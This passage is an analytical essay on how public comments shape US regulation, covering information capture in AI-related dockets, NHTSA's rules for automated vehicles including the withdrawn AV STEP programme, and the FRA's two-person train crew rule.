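Opponents have to read that material before they can rebut it. A public-interest group with two lawyers will struggle to get through it, and to persuade donors that a dispute about test methods deserves their money, so it may eventually give up. The agency then has a huge file and a credible threat of a lawsuit from one side, and no opponent to point out which claims are weak. Officials may not give in on everything, but Wagner expects at least some of their choices to shift toward that side.

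Wagner argues that courts make this worse because they fault agencies for explaining too little and apparently never for explaining too much. EPA typically writes more than a hundred pages in response to comments, even for minor rules. Long, technical rules are harder for outsiders to follow, so fewer of them take part.

There is evidence that opponents are often missing from the comment record. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier study of EPA's rules on toxic air pollutants, in which public-interest groups commented on only 48 percent of the rules. Industry sent an average of 35 comments per rule, and public-interest groups sent 2.4. These figures don't show why the groups stayed away. The paperwork might have been too much for them, but they might also have thought the rules were unimportant or been content with them. Industry had also contacted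 EPA an average of 84 times before each proposal came out.

### Does the AI study count against it?

The best evidence for Tran's conclusion is a total that the paper does not emphasise. Civil society organisations and universities together cited research articles 2,448 times, while businesses and trade associations cited them 1,191 times. These counts are not adjusted for length or anything else, so they show what reached the agencies. Companies did not overwhelm other commenters with published research in these dockets. Civil society groups and universities also took part in large numbers, unlike in the toxic air rules.

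The study is also weaker evidence about information capture than it appears. Its main comparison holds comment length constant, but Wagner's theory is about volume. In the model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4 (assuming natural logarithms). A business that writes twice as much as a university would therefore be expected to cite about as many sources, roughly 9.6, while leaving the agency and its opponents with twice as many pages to read. A company that sends 80 pages with few citations per page could look modest in this analysis and still overwhelm everyone else.

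Citation counts also miss the internal information that gives companies their advantage. If an AI developer tells an agency how often its model gave dangerous answers in internal tests, nobody outside the company can check the figure, and it adds nothing to the company's citation count. University researchers have to cite published work because they usually have nothing else to go on. A low count for businesses is therefore consistent with an information advantage, and might even result from it.

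Wagner's theory of capture depends on an agency's duty to answer comments and the threat of a lawsuit, which most of the AI dockets probably lacked. Finding little sign of capture in those dockets is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if an agency proposed a binding rule on AI models.

The researchers removed short comments, most of which came from individuals, so the figures for individuals describe the unusual few who wrote two pages or more. Some of the short comments may still have been useful. Spangher and colleagues, whose DOCKET data cover all kinds of federal rules, classed nearly one in ten comments from individuals as technical. The rate among short comments is probably lower, but even 3 percent of the 8,327 would be about 250 comments.

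The sample also leaves out dockets that led to no government response, which may have attracted a different mix of people. The paper counts 40 dockets, but the table for one of its main models groups all 2,664 comments into 26, with no explanation for the difference. The counts also don't show whether any of the evidence influenced officials.

### What each group argues about

Spangher and colleagues, by contrast, say their data confirm Wagner's theory. They had a language model assign one main concern to each claim in the comments, across all the agencies in DOCKET. The table shows the percentage of each group's claims that fell under each of six concerns. The rows don't add up to 100 because the table leaves out fairness, procedure and a residual category.

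| Group | Costs and jobs | Legal authority | Safety | Public health | Environment | Science and methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 63 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| Law firms | 13 | 67 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Labour unions | 30 | 3 | 39 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert organisations | 25 | 7 | 2 | 29 | 7 | 14 |
| Government bodies | 19 | 18 | 2 | 6 | 23 | 8 |
| Advocacy groups | 10 | 9 | 2 | 11 | 44 | 3 |
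| Individuals | 7 | 5 | 1 | 20 | 35 | Under 1 |

Industry mostly writes about costs, law firms about whether the agency has the power to act, and unions about safety first, then costs and jobs. Law firms usually write for clients, so some of industry's legal arguments are probably counted in the law firms' row. Individuals sent about 7.7 million of these comments, industry about 164,000, unions about 5,500, and law firms about 4,000.

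Groups argue differently partly because they comment on different rules. Unions, for example, write a lot about safety partly because they comment on workplace safety rules. To check for this, the researchers compared groups within the same docket, using a measure of how far two sets of percentages differ. The average difference was 0.18 between groups in the same docket and 0.42 across different dockets. So groups still argue differently about the same rule, but the difference is less than half as large.

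The union figures are particularly unstable. The share of union arguments about safety averaged 39 percent across agencies, with a spread of 30 points either way, and was about three quarters in a smaller set of 558 dockets. The 39 percent average is therefore not a reliable estimate for a docket about AI. Environmental concerns, which dominate the rows for individuals and advocacy groups, are also likely to matter less in AI dockets.

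These percentages show that industry and law firms concentrate on arguments that agencies have to take seriously. Like the citation counts, they don't test the central claim of Wagner's theory, because they don't show that the volume of those arguments drove anyone else away or that agencies gave way to them. DOCKET's separate estimates of how often agencies adopted commenters' wording don't settle that either.

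### Which arguments an agency must answer

The table still matters because agencies face different consequences for ignoring different kinds of argument. A claim that the agency lacks legal authority is the most dangerous to ignore because, if the claim is correct, a court can strike down the whole rule, even if the policy is sensible.

Cost evidence matters because Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, requires agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of significant rules and send those rules to the White House for review. An agency that ignored a well-documented cost estimate may have to explain why during that review. The order gives commenters no right to sue, but a cost objection can still reach court if the agency's own reasoning relied on costs, as EPA's did in the air pollution case it lost in 2024.

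If a union comments on a safety issue and attaches injury records showing that the agency has underestimated a risk, the agency needs to respond. If a hundred of the union's members each describe a near miss, the agency may learn a great deal but still have little to fear from not responding.

Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, explain this by distinguishing arguments based on technical expertise, on the balance of competing interests, and on the experience and history of a particular community. Courts generally hold agencies to account only for ignoring the first two kinds, which businesses and large advocacy groups are good at making. Most individuals use the third. In the researchers' earlier study of five climate and energy proposals, 98 percent of comments came from individuals, mostly as identical campaign letters. Organised groups sent much longer submissions,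 which the researchers think were partly meant to build a record for later lawsuits. Both work for the Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, but their description of the law matches Wagner's.

Suppose an agency proposes that companies must label images made by AI. An illustrator writes that her income has halved since image generators appeared. That is first-hand evidence about the effects of AI, but the agency does not have to respond to it, because accepting it would not require changing the labelling rule. If a trade association argues that no statute allows the agency to require labels, the agency will have to respond in detail, even if the association has no evidence about the effects of AI.

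The line between the two kinds of comment is not completely fixed. Wagner cites *Adams v. EPA* (1994), in which a federal appeals court held that EPA was wrong to dismiss comments as too vague to answer. Commenters can also cross the line by gathering evidence. If the illustrator's professional association surveyed its members and showed that buyers ignored labels below a certain size, it would have a factual objection to the text of the rule. A survey takes money and staff, which is one reason organised groups do better under this system even when individual commenters are right.

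Officials may prefer an association's letter to an illustrator's, even when the agency has only requested information and doesn't have to respond to comments. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators in which respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

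## What did comments do to federal rules for driverless cars?

NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency, writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which apply to every new car sold in the United States and cover features such as brakes, mirrors and airbags. Many of the standards assume a human driver, so a car with no steering wheel or pedals can fail several of them however well it drives. None tests how well an automated driving system drives.

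Developers have mostly asked NHTSA to remove the requirements that assume a human driver, while safety groups and transport unions have asked for a mandatory test of how the vehicles drive. By late 2026 the agency had proposed a good part of what developers wanted and had barely started on the test. The developers' comments may not explain this outcome, because NHTSA made several of the changes they liked best without asking for comments first.

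| Date | Proceeding | Form | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Automated Driving Systems 2.0 | Voluntary guidance | No binding requirements |
| 2018–2019 | Regulatory barriers | Request for comments, then advance notice | Proposals on individual standards in 2026 |
| 2020–2022 | Occupant protection | Proposed rule, then final rule | Final in March 2022 |
| December 2020 | Safety framework | Advance notice | No standard; new effort announced in March 2026 |
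| January 2025 | AV STEP oversight programme | Proposed rule | Withdrawn in June 2026 |
| April 2025 | Crash reporting | Amended order | Lighter reporting from June 2025 |
| March–October 2026 | Gear displays, wipers, brakes, lights and others | Proposed rules | Proposals published or announced |
| Planned | Performance standard for automated driving | Advance notice | Scheduled for October 2026 |

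### From guidance to a first rule

NHTSA's 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, was voluntary. It listed safety topics for developers to consider and encouraged them to publish assessments of their own work. It set no pass-or-fail standard, and NHTSA did not have to respond to people who thought it was too weak.

In February 2018, NHTSA asked the public which existing standards obstructed vehicles with no manual controls or with unusual seating. In May 2019 it published an advance notice, *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019), on how to check compliance when, for example, a test procedure calls for someone to press a pedal the car doesn't have. Both documents had the same title, and it shaped the discussion, because anyone who wanted a new requirement had to argue with the premise of the notice.

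Developers had good reason to focus on NHTSA because Congress had done little to help them. The World Law Group (2019), a network of law firms, noted that the Department of Transportation was using its existing powers instead of waiting for legislation. Six years later, efforts in Congress to make robotaxis easier to deploy had still not succeeded, according to Claims Journal's *Automakers, Tech Industry Urge Trump to Speed Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2025).

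The December 2020 advance notice, NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety*, came closer to what safety groups wanted. It set out options ranging from voluntary self-assessment to mandatory reporting and binding standards. No performance standard followed. In its next ambitious proposal, four years later, NHTSA wrote that the data, methods and metrics for such a standard "do not yet exist".

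Only one of these early proceedings, on occupant protection, ended in a final rule. NHTSA proposed the rule in 2020 and finalized it in March 2022. It revised definitions that assumed a driver and excluded vehicles designed to carry no people, such as delivery pods, from standards that protect occupants. It is hard to credit comments with the rule's direction, since the agency had set out to adapt its standards two years before proposing the rule.

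The most consequential part of the 2022 crash protection rule may have been its definition of "manually operated driving controls," which helped decide which developers would gain from later rules. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) explains that the 2022 rule defined them as controls an occupant could use to steer or change speed, whether or not anyone is using them. NHTSA now offers relief only to vehicles that have no such controls, so a developer that converts an ordinary car and leaves the steering wheel in place must still meet every existing requirement.

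### What AV STEP offered

NHTSA published *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, or AV STEP, in the Federal Register on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It was an attempt to get information from companies that, under existing law, may put automated vehicles on public roads without the agency's permission if the vehicles meet federal standards and comply with state and local law. Only vehicles that fail a federal standard need an exemption.

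AV STEP offered companies a new exemption route designed for automated vehicles and a chance to show the public that they took safety seriously. In return, an applicant would submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given place. An independent assessor would review it. Once admitted, the company would report to NHTSA regularly and after certain events, and the agency would publish much of what it received.

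The programme had two levels, Step 1 for vehicles with trained staff ready to intervene and Step 2 for vehicles without them. NHTSA stressed that admission would not be an assurance of safety and that the agency would keep its usual powers to investigate defects. Participation was voluntary, so the programme could work only if companies thought the exemptions and publicity were worth the paperwork.

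### What the carmakers and the unions asked for

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) represents the makers of most cars sold in the United States, along with parts suppliers and developers of automated driving systems. It commented on March 17, 2025, the last day of the comment period. The association said it hoped the process would succeed and did not ask NHTSA to drop AV STEP, but it wanted a much lighter version.

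Many of the association's requests were specific enough for NHTSA to act on. NHTSA had proposed that companies report "aggressive jerk", a sudden change in acceleration. The association replied that high jerk without high acceleration probably meant an uncomfortable ride, and that the reports on acceleration and braking would already cover the dangerous cases. NHTSA also wanted reports of traffic violations whether or not police had issued a ticket. The association pointed out that a company might then have to file a report within five days every time a car drifted over a speed limit, and asked NHTSA to count only ticketed offences. It also objected to listing ZIP codes for vehicles that might drive on any highway in the country.

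Other requests would have changed what companies had to do and what they got in return. Companies would certify their own safety cases without an outside assessor, as they already certify that their cars meet federal standards. An application would be approved automatically if NHTSA did not decide on it within 180 days. Participants would get exemptions for large numbers of vehicles and protection from state and local rules on vehicle design and performance. The terms of participation would be the same for everyone and known in advance. The association also wanted lighter requirements for privately owned cars that drive themselves only some of the time, which the proposal effectively excluded.

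The proposal had raised questions about equity, access, labour and the workforce. The association called them important but "secondary to the safety case" and asked NHTSA to leave them until the programme had developed.

The Transportation Trades Department, which represents 37 unions in the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, commented on the same day in *NHTSA's Proposed Rule for AV Step Raises Serious Safety Concerns* (2025). The unions' members include bus drivers, rail workers and first responders. The comment began with NHTSA's admission that it lacked the metrics for a safety standard. The unions argued that if nobody could yet measure whether these vehicles were safe, it made no sense to rely on volunteers who would choose their own measures. They asked for mandatory, enforceable federal standards.

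That argument has a gap. By law, a safety standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms, so an agency cannot write one without metrics. The missing metrics are a reason for caution about deployment, but they are also NHTSA's reason for not having a standard. The unions had a stronger case where they asked for duties that an agency could impose on every operator without measuring how well a car drives, such as reporting crashes, training backup drivers and giving firefighters a procedure for approaching a driverless car.

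The unions' most distinctive request was for worker protection. They said the proposal contained no safety protocols for people working around these vehicles. Staff in Step 1 vehicles, they argued, would have ill-defined duties, and companies might rely on them too heavily or put new mental strain on them. In Step 2, mechanics, roadside crews and emergency workers would have to deal with cars with nobody inside. The unions also noted that the programme's public-interest test left out labour effects, although NHTSA had acknowledged there would be some. They complained that the agency had ignored advice sent in reply to the 2020 notice by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot regulate.

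In their letters, the carmakers and the unions both criticised the independent assessors. The carmakers doubted that outsiders could do the job and wanted to keep self-certification. The unions feared that companies would shop for a lenient assessor, because the proposal included no penalty for careless ones. They suggested copying the Federal Aviation Administration, which can revoke a doctor's authority to examine aviation staff if the doctor passes people who should have failed.

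### Why NHTSA withdrew it

NHTSA withdrew AV STEP on June 26, 2026. In its official summary, it attributed the decision to its own re-evaluation, the comments, and progress on other initiatives. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, quotes the detailed reasons. NHTSA had wanted AV STEP to bring a large share of automated driving under its oversight, but industry's response suggested that participation would be "minimal". The agency also cited disagreement about how the programme should fit with state and local rules, and concerns about the independent assessors.

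NHTSA supported its forecast of low participation by quoting the carmakers' warning that for most applicants the reporting burden "would outweigh the benefit of program participation". It also cited the ACES Mobility Coalition, which thought AV STEP added burdens "without providing any meaningful regulatory or safety benefits". The National Safety Council, a non-profit, had asked the agency to make the programme mandatory.

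The carmakers' letter recommends simplifying the programme and reducing the burden immediately after giving the warning. NHTSA accepted the warning but ignored the recommendation. The table shows what happened to the requests in the two letters.

| Request | Made by | Position after the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reporting | Carmakers | AV STEP reports never began; NHTSA separately trimmed crash reporting |
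| Let companies certify their own safety cases | Carmakers | No outside assessment |
| Approve applications by default after 180 days | Carmakers | Quicker exemption reviews, but no default approval |
| Exempt large numbers of vehicles | Carmakers | Lost with the programme |
| Set the same terms for every participant | Carmakers | NHTSA now tailors exemption terms to each manufacturer |
| Override state rules for participants | Carmakers | Lost, but a future standard could do this |
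| Leave labour and equity until later | Carmakers | No programme in which to raise them |
| Write mandatory standards | Unions | NHTSA has begun work on one |
| Protect workers around the vehicles | Unions | No AV STEP rule to contain the protections |
| Hold assessors accountable | Unions | No assessors |
| Count labour effects in the public-interest test | Unions | No AV STEP test |

The carmakers clearly gained more than the unions, though less than they had asked for. The exemption power behind AV STEP doesn't limit the number of vehicles, as they noted in their letter. The ordinary commercial exemption limits most applicants to 2,500 vehicles a year, the number Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox requested in the petition described in Claims Journal's *US Seeks Comment on Zoox Petition to Deploy Robotaxis Without Steering Wheels* (2026). On uniform terms, the carmakers got the opposite of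 what they wanted. The unions got nothing from AV STEP itself except the end of a programme they considered a misleading endorsement of unproven technology.

It is less clear that the comments caused any of this. The argument that they did rests on the fact that only the companies could say whether they would join. Other people can test a firm's claim that a mandatory NHTSA rule is too expensive, but a firm that says it won't volunteer can make that true by staying out. This gives companies something close to a veto over any voluntary programme, and no union or safety group has an equivalent.

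However, NHTSA had an option between the full programme and none. The January 2025 notice had described a less stringent alternative, and the carmakers had asked for parts of it. Because the public had already had a chance to comment on that alternative, the agency could probably have adopted it without starting again. If low participation had been its only worry, it would at least have been tempted to do so. Making the programme mandatory, as the National Safety Council wanted, would also have solved the participation problem, but would almost certainly have needed a new proposal.

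The change of government seems to me the better explanation, or at least most of it. The outgoing administration had proposed AV STEP. The new one announced its own automated vehicle framework on April 24, 2025, 38 days after the comment period closed, with the aim of removing barriers and speeding up commercial deployment. Carmakers and technology groups were also making their case outside the comment process, including in a letter urging faster deployment that Claims Journal reported the day after the AV STEP deadline. Given its new agenda, the agency would probably have dropped AV STEP even without the comments, which gave it defensible reasons to cite in the notice.

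Studies that compare proposed and final rules cannot include withdrawn proposals, which have no final text. A case in which industry escaped an entire reporting programme this way would therefore not appear in their results.

### Changes made by letter and order

NHTSA said other initiatives were already meeting AV STEP's goals. For example, it had extended a research exemption programme to vehicles built in the United States, streamlined the ordinary commercial exemption and cut back crash reporting. It did not propose any of these three changes for public comment first. It announced both exemption changes by letter, the research one in an open letter from its chief counsel, and changed crash reporting by amending an enforcement order.

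According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency began using the new commercial exemption process as soon as it was announced in June 2025. It asked for public comments on the accompanying guidance more than 13 months later, on July 31, 2026. The statute still requires NHTSA to publish each petition for a commercial exemption and take comments on it, as it did with Zoox. For research exemptions, the agency typically discusses the request with the applicant and then sends a decision letter. It granted research exemptions for more than 460 imported vehicles between 2016 and 2025.

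Crash reporting matters more to safety groups than either exemption. The Standing General Order of 2021 requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems. Before the order, NHTSA learned of such crashes from the news, the police or companies that chose to mention them. Companies have not always reported truthfully. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi unit, admitted in November 2024 that it had submitted a false report to influence an NHTSA investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

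The April 2025 amendment, which took effect that June, removed the requirement to report some kinds of crash, ended duplicate reports of the same crash by several companies, and stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. It also changed some deadlines. NHTSA says companies must still report most of the crashes they had to report before, and that the ones it dropped had seldom led to follow-up or were unlikely to have much to do with the automation.

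The second half of that explanation is stronger than the first, because ending duplicate reports harms nobody. But whether the agency follows up on a crash depends on its staff and priorities as well as on the danger, and minor crashes can reveal a pattern before a serious one happens. Once companies stop reporting minor crashes, outsiders cannot check whether the agency was right.

NHTSA made the amendment without a draft or comment period, so there is no file of requests to compare with the result. The closest thing to a request is the carmakers' AV STEP letter, written five weeks earlier, in which they objected to reporting crashes that happened while the automated system was switched off and called the proposed reporting far too heavy. But they were writing about a different set of reports, and NHTSA attributes the amendment to its own experience of reading crash data.

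Comments came later, and only because a separate law, the Paperwork Reduction Act, requires agencies to consult the public when they renew a demand for information. NHTSA opened a 60-day comment period on March 4, 2026, almost a year after the amendment, and received fourteen comments, according to its *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Consumer Reports called mandatory reporting essential to NHTSA's safety mandate in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. In May the agency asked the White House budget office to approve the streamlined version for three years.

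Under the reduced reporting requirements, NHTSA still received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance between June and the end of 2025. By July 2026, its follow-up with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The agency is now drafting a rule to make the order permanent. It will have to publish a proposal, which will give safety groups their first chance to make NHTSA defend on the record its choice of which crashes companies must report.

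### The 2026 proposals on manual controls

In March 2026, NHTSA proposed changes to its standards that developers had been requesting since 2018. Vehicles without manual controls would no longer have to display the selected gear or meet the standards on windscreen wipers and defrosters. In April it proposed changing where the tyre-information label goes, since the label must currently be on the driver's side and a driverless car may not have one.

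These are easy cases because a gear display exists to stop a driver from selecting the wrong gear, and NHTSA reasoned that it does nothing for safety if no person can shift. The agency did not quantify costs or benefits. It assumed that without the change, companies would apply for exemptions instead of installing a useless display, and it asked for evidence of any safety problem it had missed.

Under the June proposal, a vehicle with no manual controls would not need a brake pedal or a hand-operated parking brake. An onboard system would have to give the command to brake, so a vehicle that only a remote operator could stop would not qualify. Vehicles without manual controls would have to stop within the same distance as any other car. Crowell & Moring report that NHTSA would measure that distance from when the system sends the electronic command, instead of from when a foot presses the pedal,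 and that it considers the two equivalent.

The federal brake standard tests the brakes but has never covered the time a driver takes to notice a child in the road, because states license human drivers separately. In an automated car, the product itself has to notice the child, and no federal standard covers that. A car could pass the revised brake test and still hit someone because its software detected them too late.

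According to Axios' *Trump speeds rewrite of auto safety rules for the driverless era* (2026), safety advocates don't object to removing outdated rules, but they want NHTSA to set safety benchmarks for automated vehicles first. Once companies can sell cars without pedals, they have less reason to support a demanding benchmark. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose members develop robotaxis and self-driving trucks, welcomed the proposals. Its chief executive, Jeff Farrah, said failing to modernise the rules would be a "dereliction of duty".

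In October NHTSA announced a proposal on vehicle lighting that included specifications for cyan lights on automated vehicles. The 2026 proposals help a small number of companies with purpose-built vehicles, including Tesla, and a general rule saves each of them from asking for its own exemption. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, argued that the changes suited Tesla on the grounds that it was the only company with a car that has no steering wheel, but Zoox's robotaxis don't have one either.

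More changes of this kind are coming. In an interview reported in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison said mirrors made no sense on a car that no human will ever drive. He also said the federal standards do not require a steering wheel, though some refer to one indirectly.

NHTSA had also asked more broadly which of its standards had outlived their purpose. It received nearly forty comments, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), and some named manual-control requirements that hold back automated vehicles. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) sent its recommendations on March 24. On June 3 the agency published 14 final rules removing obsolete text from the standards. NHTSA had probably started on those rules before the letters arrived, because ten weeks is very little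 time to read comments, propose 14 rules, take more comments and finalize the rules.

### A standard for the driving itself

On March 10, 2026, NHTSA announced that it would begin work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. The federal regulatory agenda, kept by the Office of Management and Budget, lists the project as "Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Performance Assessment" (RIN 2127-AM99). The agenda put it at the earliest stage, before any proposed rule, and scheduled an advance notice for October 2026. NHTSA intends to identify the driving skills a system must have, which it calls behavioural competencies, and design objective, repeatable tests for them.

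Unions and safety groups have wanted something like this for years, and it would be the largest gain in this history for the people who lost over AV STEP. But the carmakers also asked for it in their AV STEP letter, which urged NHTSA to collect only data that would help it write objective standards, to which companies could then certify their own vehicles.

Safety groups had a strong legal reason to worry about a weak federal standard. Once a federal safety standard is in force, states may not set a different one for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. A national test of automated driving could therefore override state requirements on whatever it covers. The regulatory agenda describes the "patchwork of State laws" as a problem, using the carmakers' word, and classifies the project as deregulatory. If a weak federal standard displaced stricter state rules, it could be worse for safety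 groups than no federal standard.

The National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) announced in *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) that it had sent NHTSA recommendations on the updated framework, focused on the needs of cities and first responders. Morrison had already told companies in July, two months before NACTO publicised its letter, to stop their cars from getting in the way of emergency crews. So if the standard ends up covering how cars behave around fire engines, that alone won't show that the cities influenced it.

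Recent failures may influence the federal rules more than any comment. Waymo, the country's largest robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars have also repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. According to Claims Journal, the standard would address problems like these.

Morrison hopes to finish it before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The occupant protection rule took about two years to go from proposal to final text, and its engineering was far more familiar. To finish by then at the same pace, NHTSA would have to publish a full proposal, with tests, by about January 2027, three months after the date it had set for asking the public how such tests should work.

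## How did unions fare in rules on driverless trucks and train crews?

Rail unions won a federal rule that keeps at least two people on most trains, and a court upheld it in August 2026. Groups representing truck drivers have had no comparable success against driverless trucks, and the only federal decision in their favor lasted ten months. Workers in both industries based their arguments mostly on safety, because the agencies have little or no authority under their statutes to protect jobs as such.

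### The same question under three presidents

American freight trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s. In a two-person crew, the engineer drives, and the conductor takes charge of the train, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. No federal rule set a minimum crew size. Vantuono noted in the trade press article *FRA Crew Size Rule* that labour agreements kept the largest railways from running one-person trains, though some smaller railways did.

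In July 2013 a train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, killing 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates train safety, asked an advisory committee whether crew size affected safety. The committee's working group could not agree, according to *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit appeals court decision that later upheld the FRA's train crew rule.

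In March 2016, under President Obama, FRA proposed a two-person minimum with exceptions for operations it considered low-risk. It admitted that it had no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on whether one-person crews were less safe. It relied mainly on two accidents and on six research reports about how crew members share their work.

In May 2019, under President Trump, FRA withdrew the proposal. It still lacked the data, but now treated that as a reason not to regulate. It read the same six reports as a list of issues for railways to consider, and said a crew rule would hold back automation. It also declared that states could not set their own minimum crew sizes.

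The union SMART-TD, which represents conductors and other train staff, sued, and in 2021 the Ninth Circuit set the withdrawal aside. According to FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size*, the judges said the agency had proposed a two-person minimum and then imposed a one-person maximum. Nobody who read the 2016 notice could have foreseen that, so the withdrawal failed the logical outgrowth test. The agency had also not addressed the safety concerns most commenters raised.

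FRA could lawfully have just dropped its proposal, but it lost because it also added a ban on state rules. The limit on late additions helped the union here, though it usually hurts groups asking for more protection.

FRA again proposed a two-person crew minimum in July 2022, under President Biden, and finalised it in April 2024. It conceded that in 2019 it had "de-emphasized" the concerns in its own research and in the comments. It also cited longer trains, uncertainty about new technology and a 41 percent rise between 2013 and 2022 in the rate of accidents caused by human error.

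Railways and their trade associations sued, and the Eleventh Circuit ruled against them 2–1 on August 11, 2026. This time the Trump administration defended the rule, and the engineers' union, BLET, said it deserved "full credit" for doing so. The Association of American Railroads and the short lines' association said they were considering their options, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule*. The National Taxpayers Union, which had supported the railways in court, expected them to ask the full court to hear the case and then to appeal to the Supreme Court (*Eleventh Circuit Upholds Full Crew Railroad Regulation 2-1*).

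### Who wrote in, and what they argued

The Federal Railroad Administration's 2022 proposal on train crew size drew about 13,576 written comments in 146 days. According to the agency's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), about 13,441 came from individuals, of whom 13,377 supported the rule and 64 opposed it. The other 135 or so came from unions, railways, officials and other organisations. More than half of the individuals used a form letter from a union or another organised group.

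FRA did not report what share of comments came from railway workers. One form letter, written from the perspective of working train crew, accounts for about 2,574 entries, or 19 percent of the total. The workers' true share was probably higher, since many wrote their own accounts and others may have signed the most common letter, which had 3,658 copies. That letter warned of medical emergencies and derailments, and blamed "Wall Street greed" for smaller crews.

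The unions based their case on what the second crew member does. BLET and SMART-TD argued that a conductor catches mistakes even on trains with positive train control, which brakes automatically to prevent certain collisions and derailments. They said the system also gave engineers more screens to watch. SMART-TD's president testified that when he was an engineer, he sounded the horn and bell at a child on the track, who did not move until the conductor ran to the front of the locomotive and waved. Other workers described uncoupling a train to let an ambulance through a blocked crossing, and pulling an unconscious driver from a truck before it burned. The firefighters' union added that emergency crews rely on train staff to tell them what the cars contain.

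Railways answered that the conductor's work could be done off the train. Union Pacific wanted to replace conductors on trains with "expeditors" who would travel by road and serve several trains. It said this would be quicker, and safer for staff, who would no longer have to walk long distances beside a stopped train. Norfolk Southern said positive train control had taken over the conductor's role. BNSF said it was negotiating with unions to move conductors to ground-based jobs with more predictable schedules.

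The railways also objected to the rule's cost. Their main association said the largest cost would be the wage savings the rule prevented. Others warned that higher costs would push freight onto the roads, which are potentially less safe.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) answered most of these points in detail in the preamble. It noted that positive train control governed only about 42 percent of the network and suffered outages. It said an expeditor was not an identical substitute for someone on the train, because a person in a truck cannot call out signals or notice the engineer falling asleep. But it accepted that ground staff could help a railway show that a particular one-person operation was safe. In *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements (New Technology and Automated Operations)*, FRA replied that the final rule would cost less than the railways had projected and that it did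 not expect freight to move to trucks.

### What changed between the draft and the final rule

| Subject | 2022 proposal | 2024 rule | Change requested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-person crews on trains with the most dangerous cargo | Banned | Allowed for established operations on smaller railways, or with FRA's approval | Railways |
| New one-person freight trains on smaller railways, without such cargo | Many needed approval | Notice to FRA, plus safety conditions | Smaller railways |
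| Fitting alerters, which stop a train if the engineer stops responding, on established one-person trains | Earlier deadline | Two-year grace period | Smaller railways |
| Trains driven by remote control | Conditions attached | Left out of the rule | Smaller railways; unions also wanted separate treatment |
| Test for approving a one-person crew | "Consistent with railroad safety" | "As safe or safer" than two people | Commenters who found the risk assessment too complex |
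| Stricter state laws | Overridden | Overridden | Unions, refused |
| Second person must be a certified conductor | No | No | Unions, refused |

More than 98 percent of the comments supported the proposal, yet most of the later changes favored the railways. The draft already included the two-person minimum the unions wanted, so success for them meant keeping it. This fits Judge-Lord's finding about groups that support a draft.

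Administrator Amit Bose nonetheless credited the supporters, saying that the volume of comments "raised legitimate safety concerns" that railways had not adequately addressed (Progressive Railroading, 2024). But the comments probably don't explain the crew minimum itself, which FRA had proposed in 2016 and again in 2022 before anyone commented on either draft.

The best evidence that a comment influenced the rule's text concerns a proposed ban on one-person crews for trains carrying dangerous cargo. Union Pacific told FRA that its expeditor plan depended on treating every train on a line alike, and that it would end the pilot if the ban stayed. The agency could not easily have known that, and it dropped the ban. Other railways also opposed the ban, so Union Pacific's letter may not have been decisive. The company still needs approval to run these trains with one person.

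The new test may have made approval harder for the railways to get. FRA said the test gave them a clearer baseline because they could now compare their plans with a two-person train, but their association told the court that it was "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice".

Transit agencies also asked for relief from the two-person crew rule. Utah's commuter railway, which had run with one-person crews since 2008, wanted a lighter process for established passenger services. The final rule has an exception for passenger trains with approved emergency plans, according to *FRA Issues Final Two Crewmember Rule*, a summary by the law firm Kaplan Kirsch. Utah's service had such a plan.

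The unions gained one procedural right that could matter for years. When a railway asks to use a one-person crew, FRA must publish the petition and take comments for 60 days, so workers can contest each request with local evidence.

### Stories as evidence

First-hand accounts from workers usually carry little legal weight, but they mattered in both lawsuits. The Ninth Circuit told FRA in 2021 that it should have considered anecdotal evidence in favour of two-person crews. In 2026 the Eleventh Circuit majority accepted such accounts, alongside the research, as support for the rule, reasoning that agencies ask for public comment in order to consider it.

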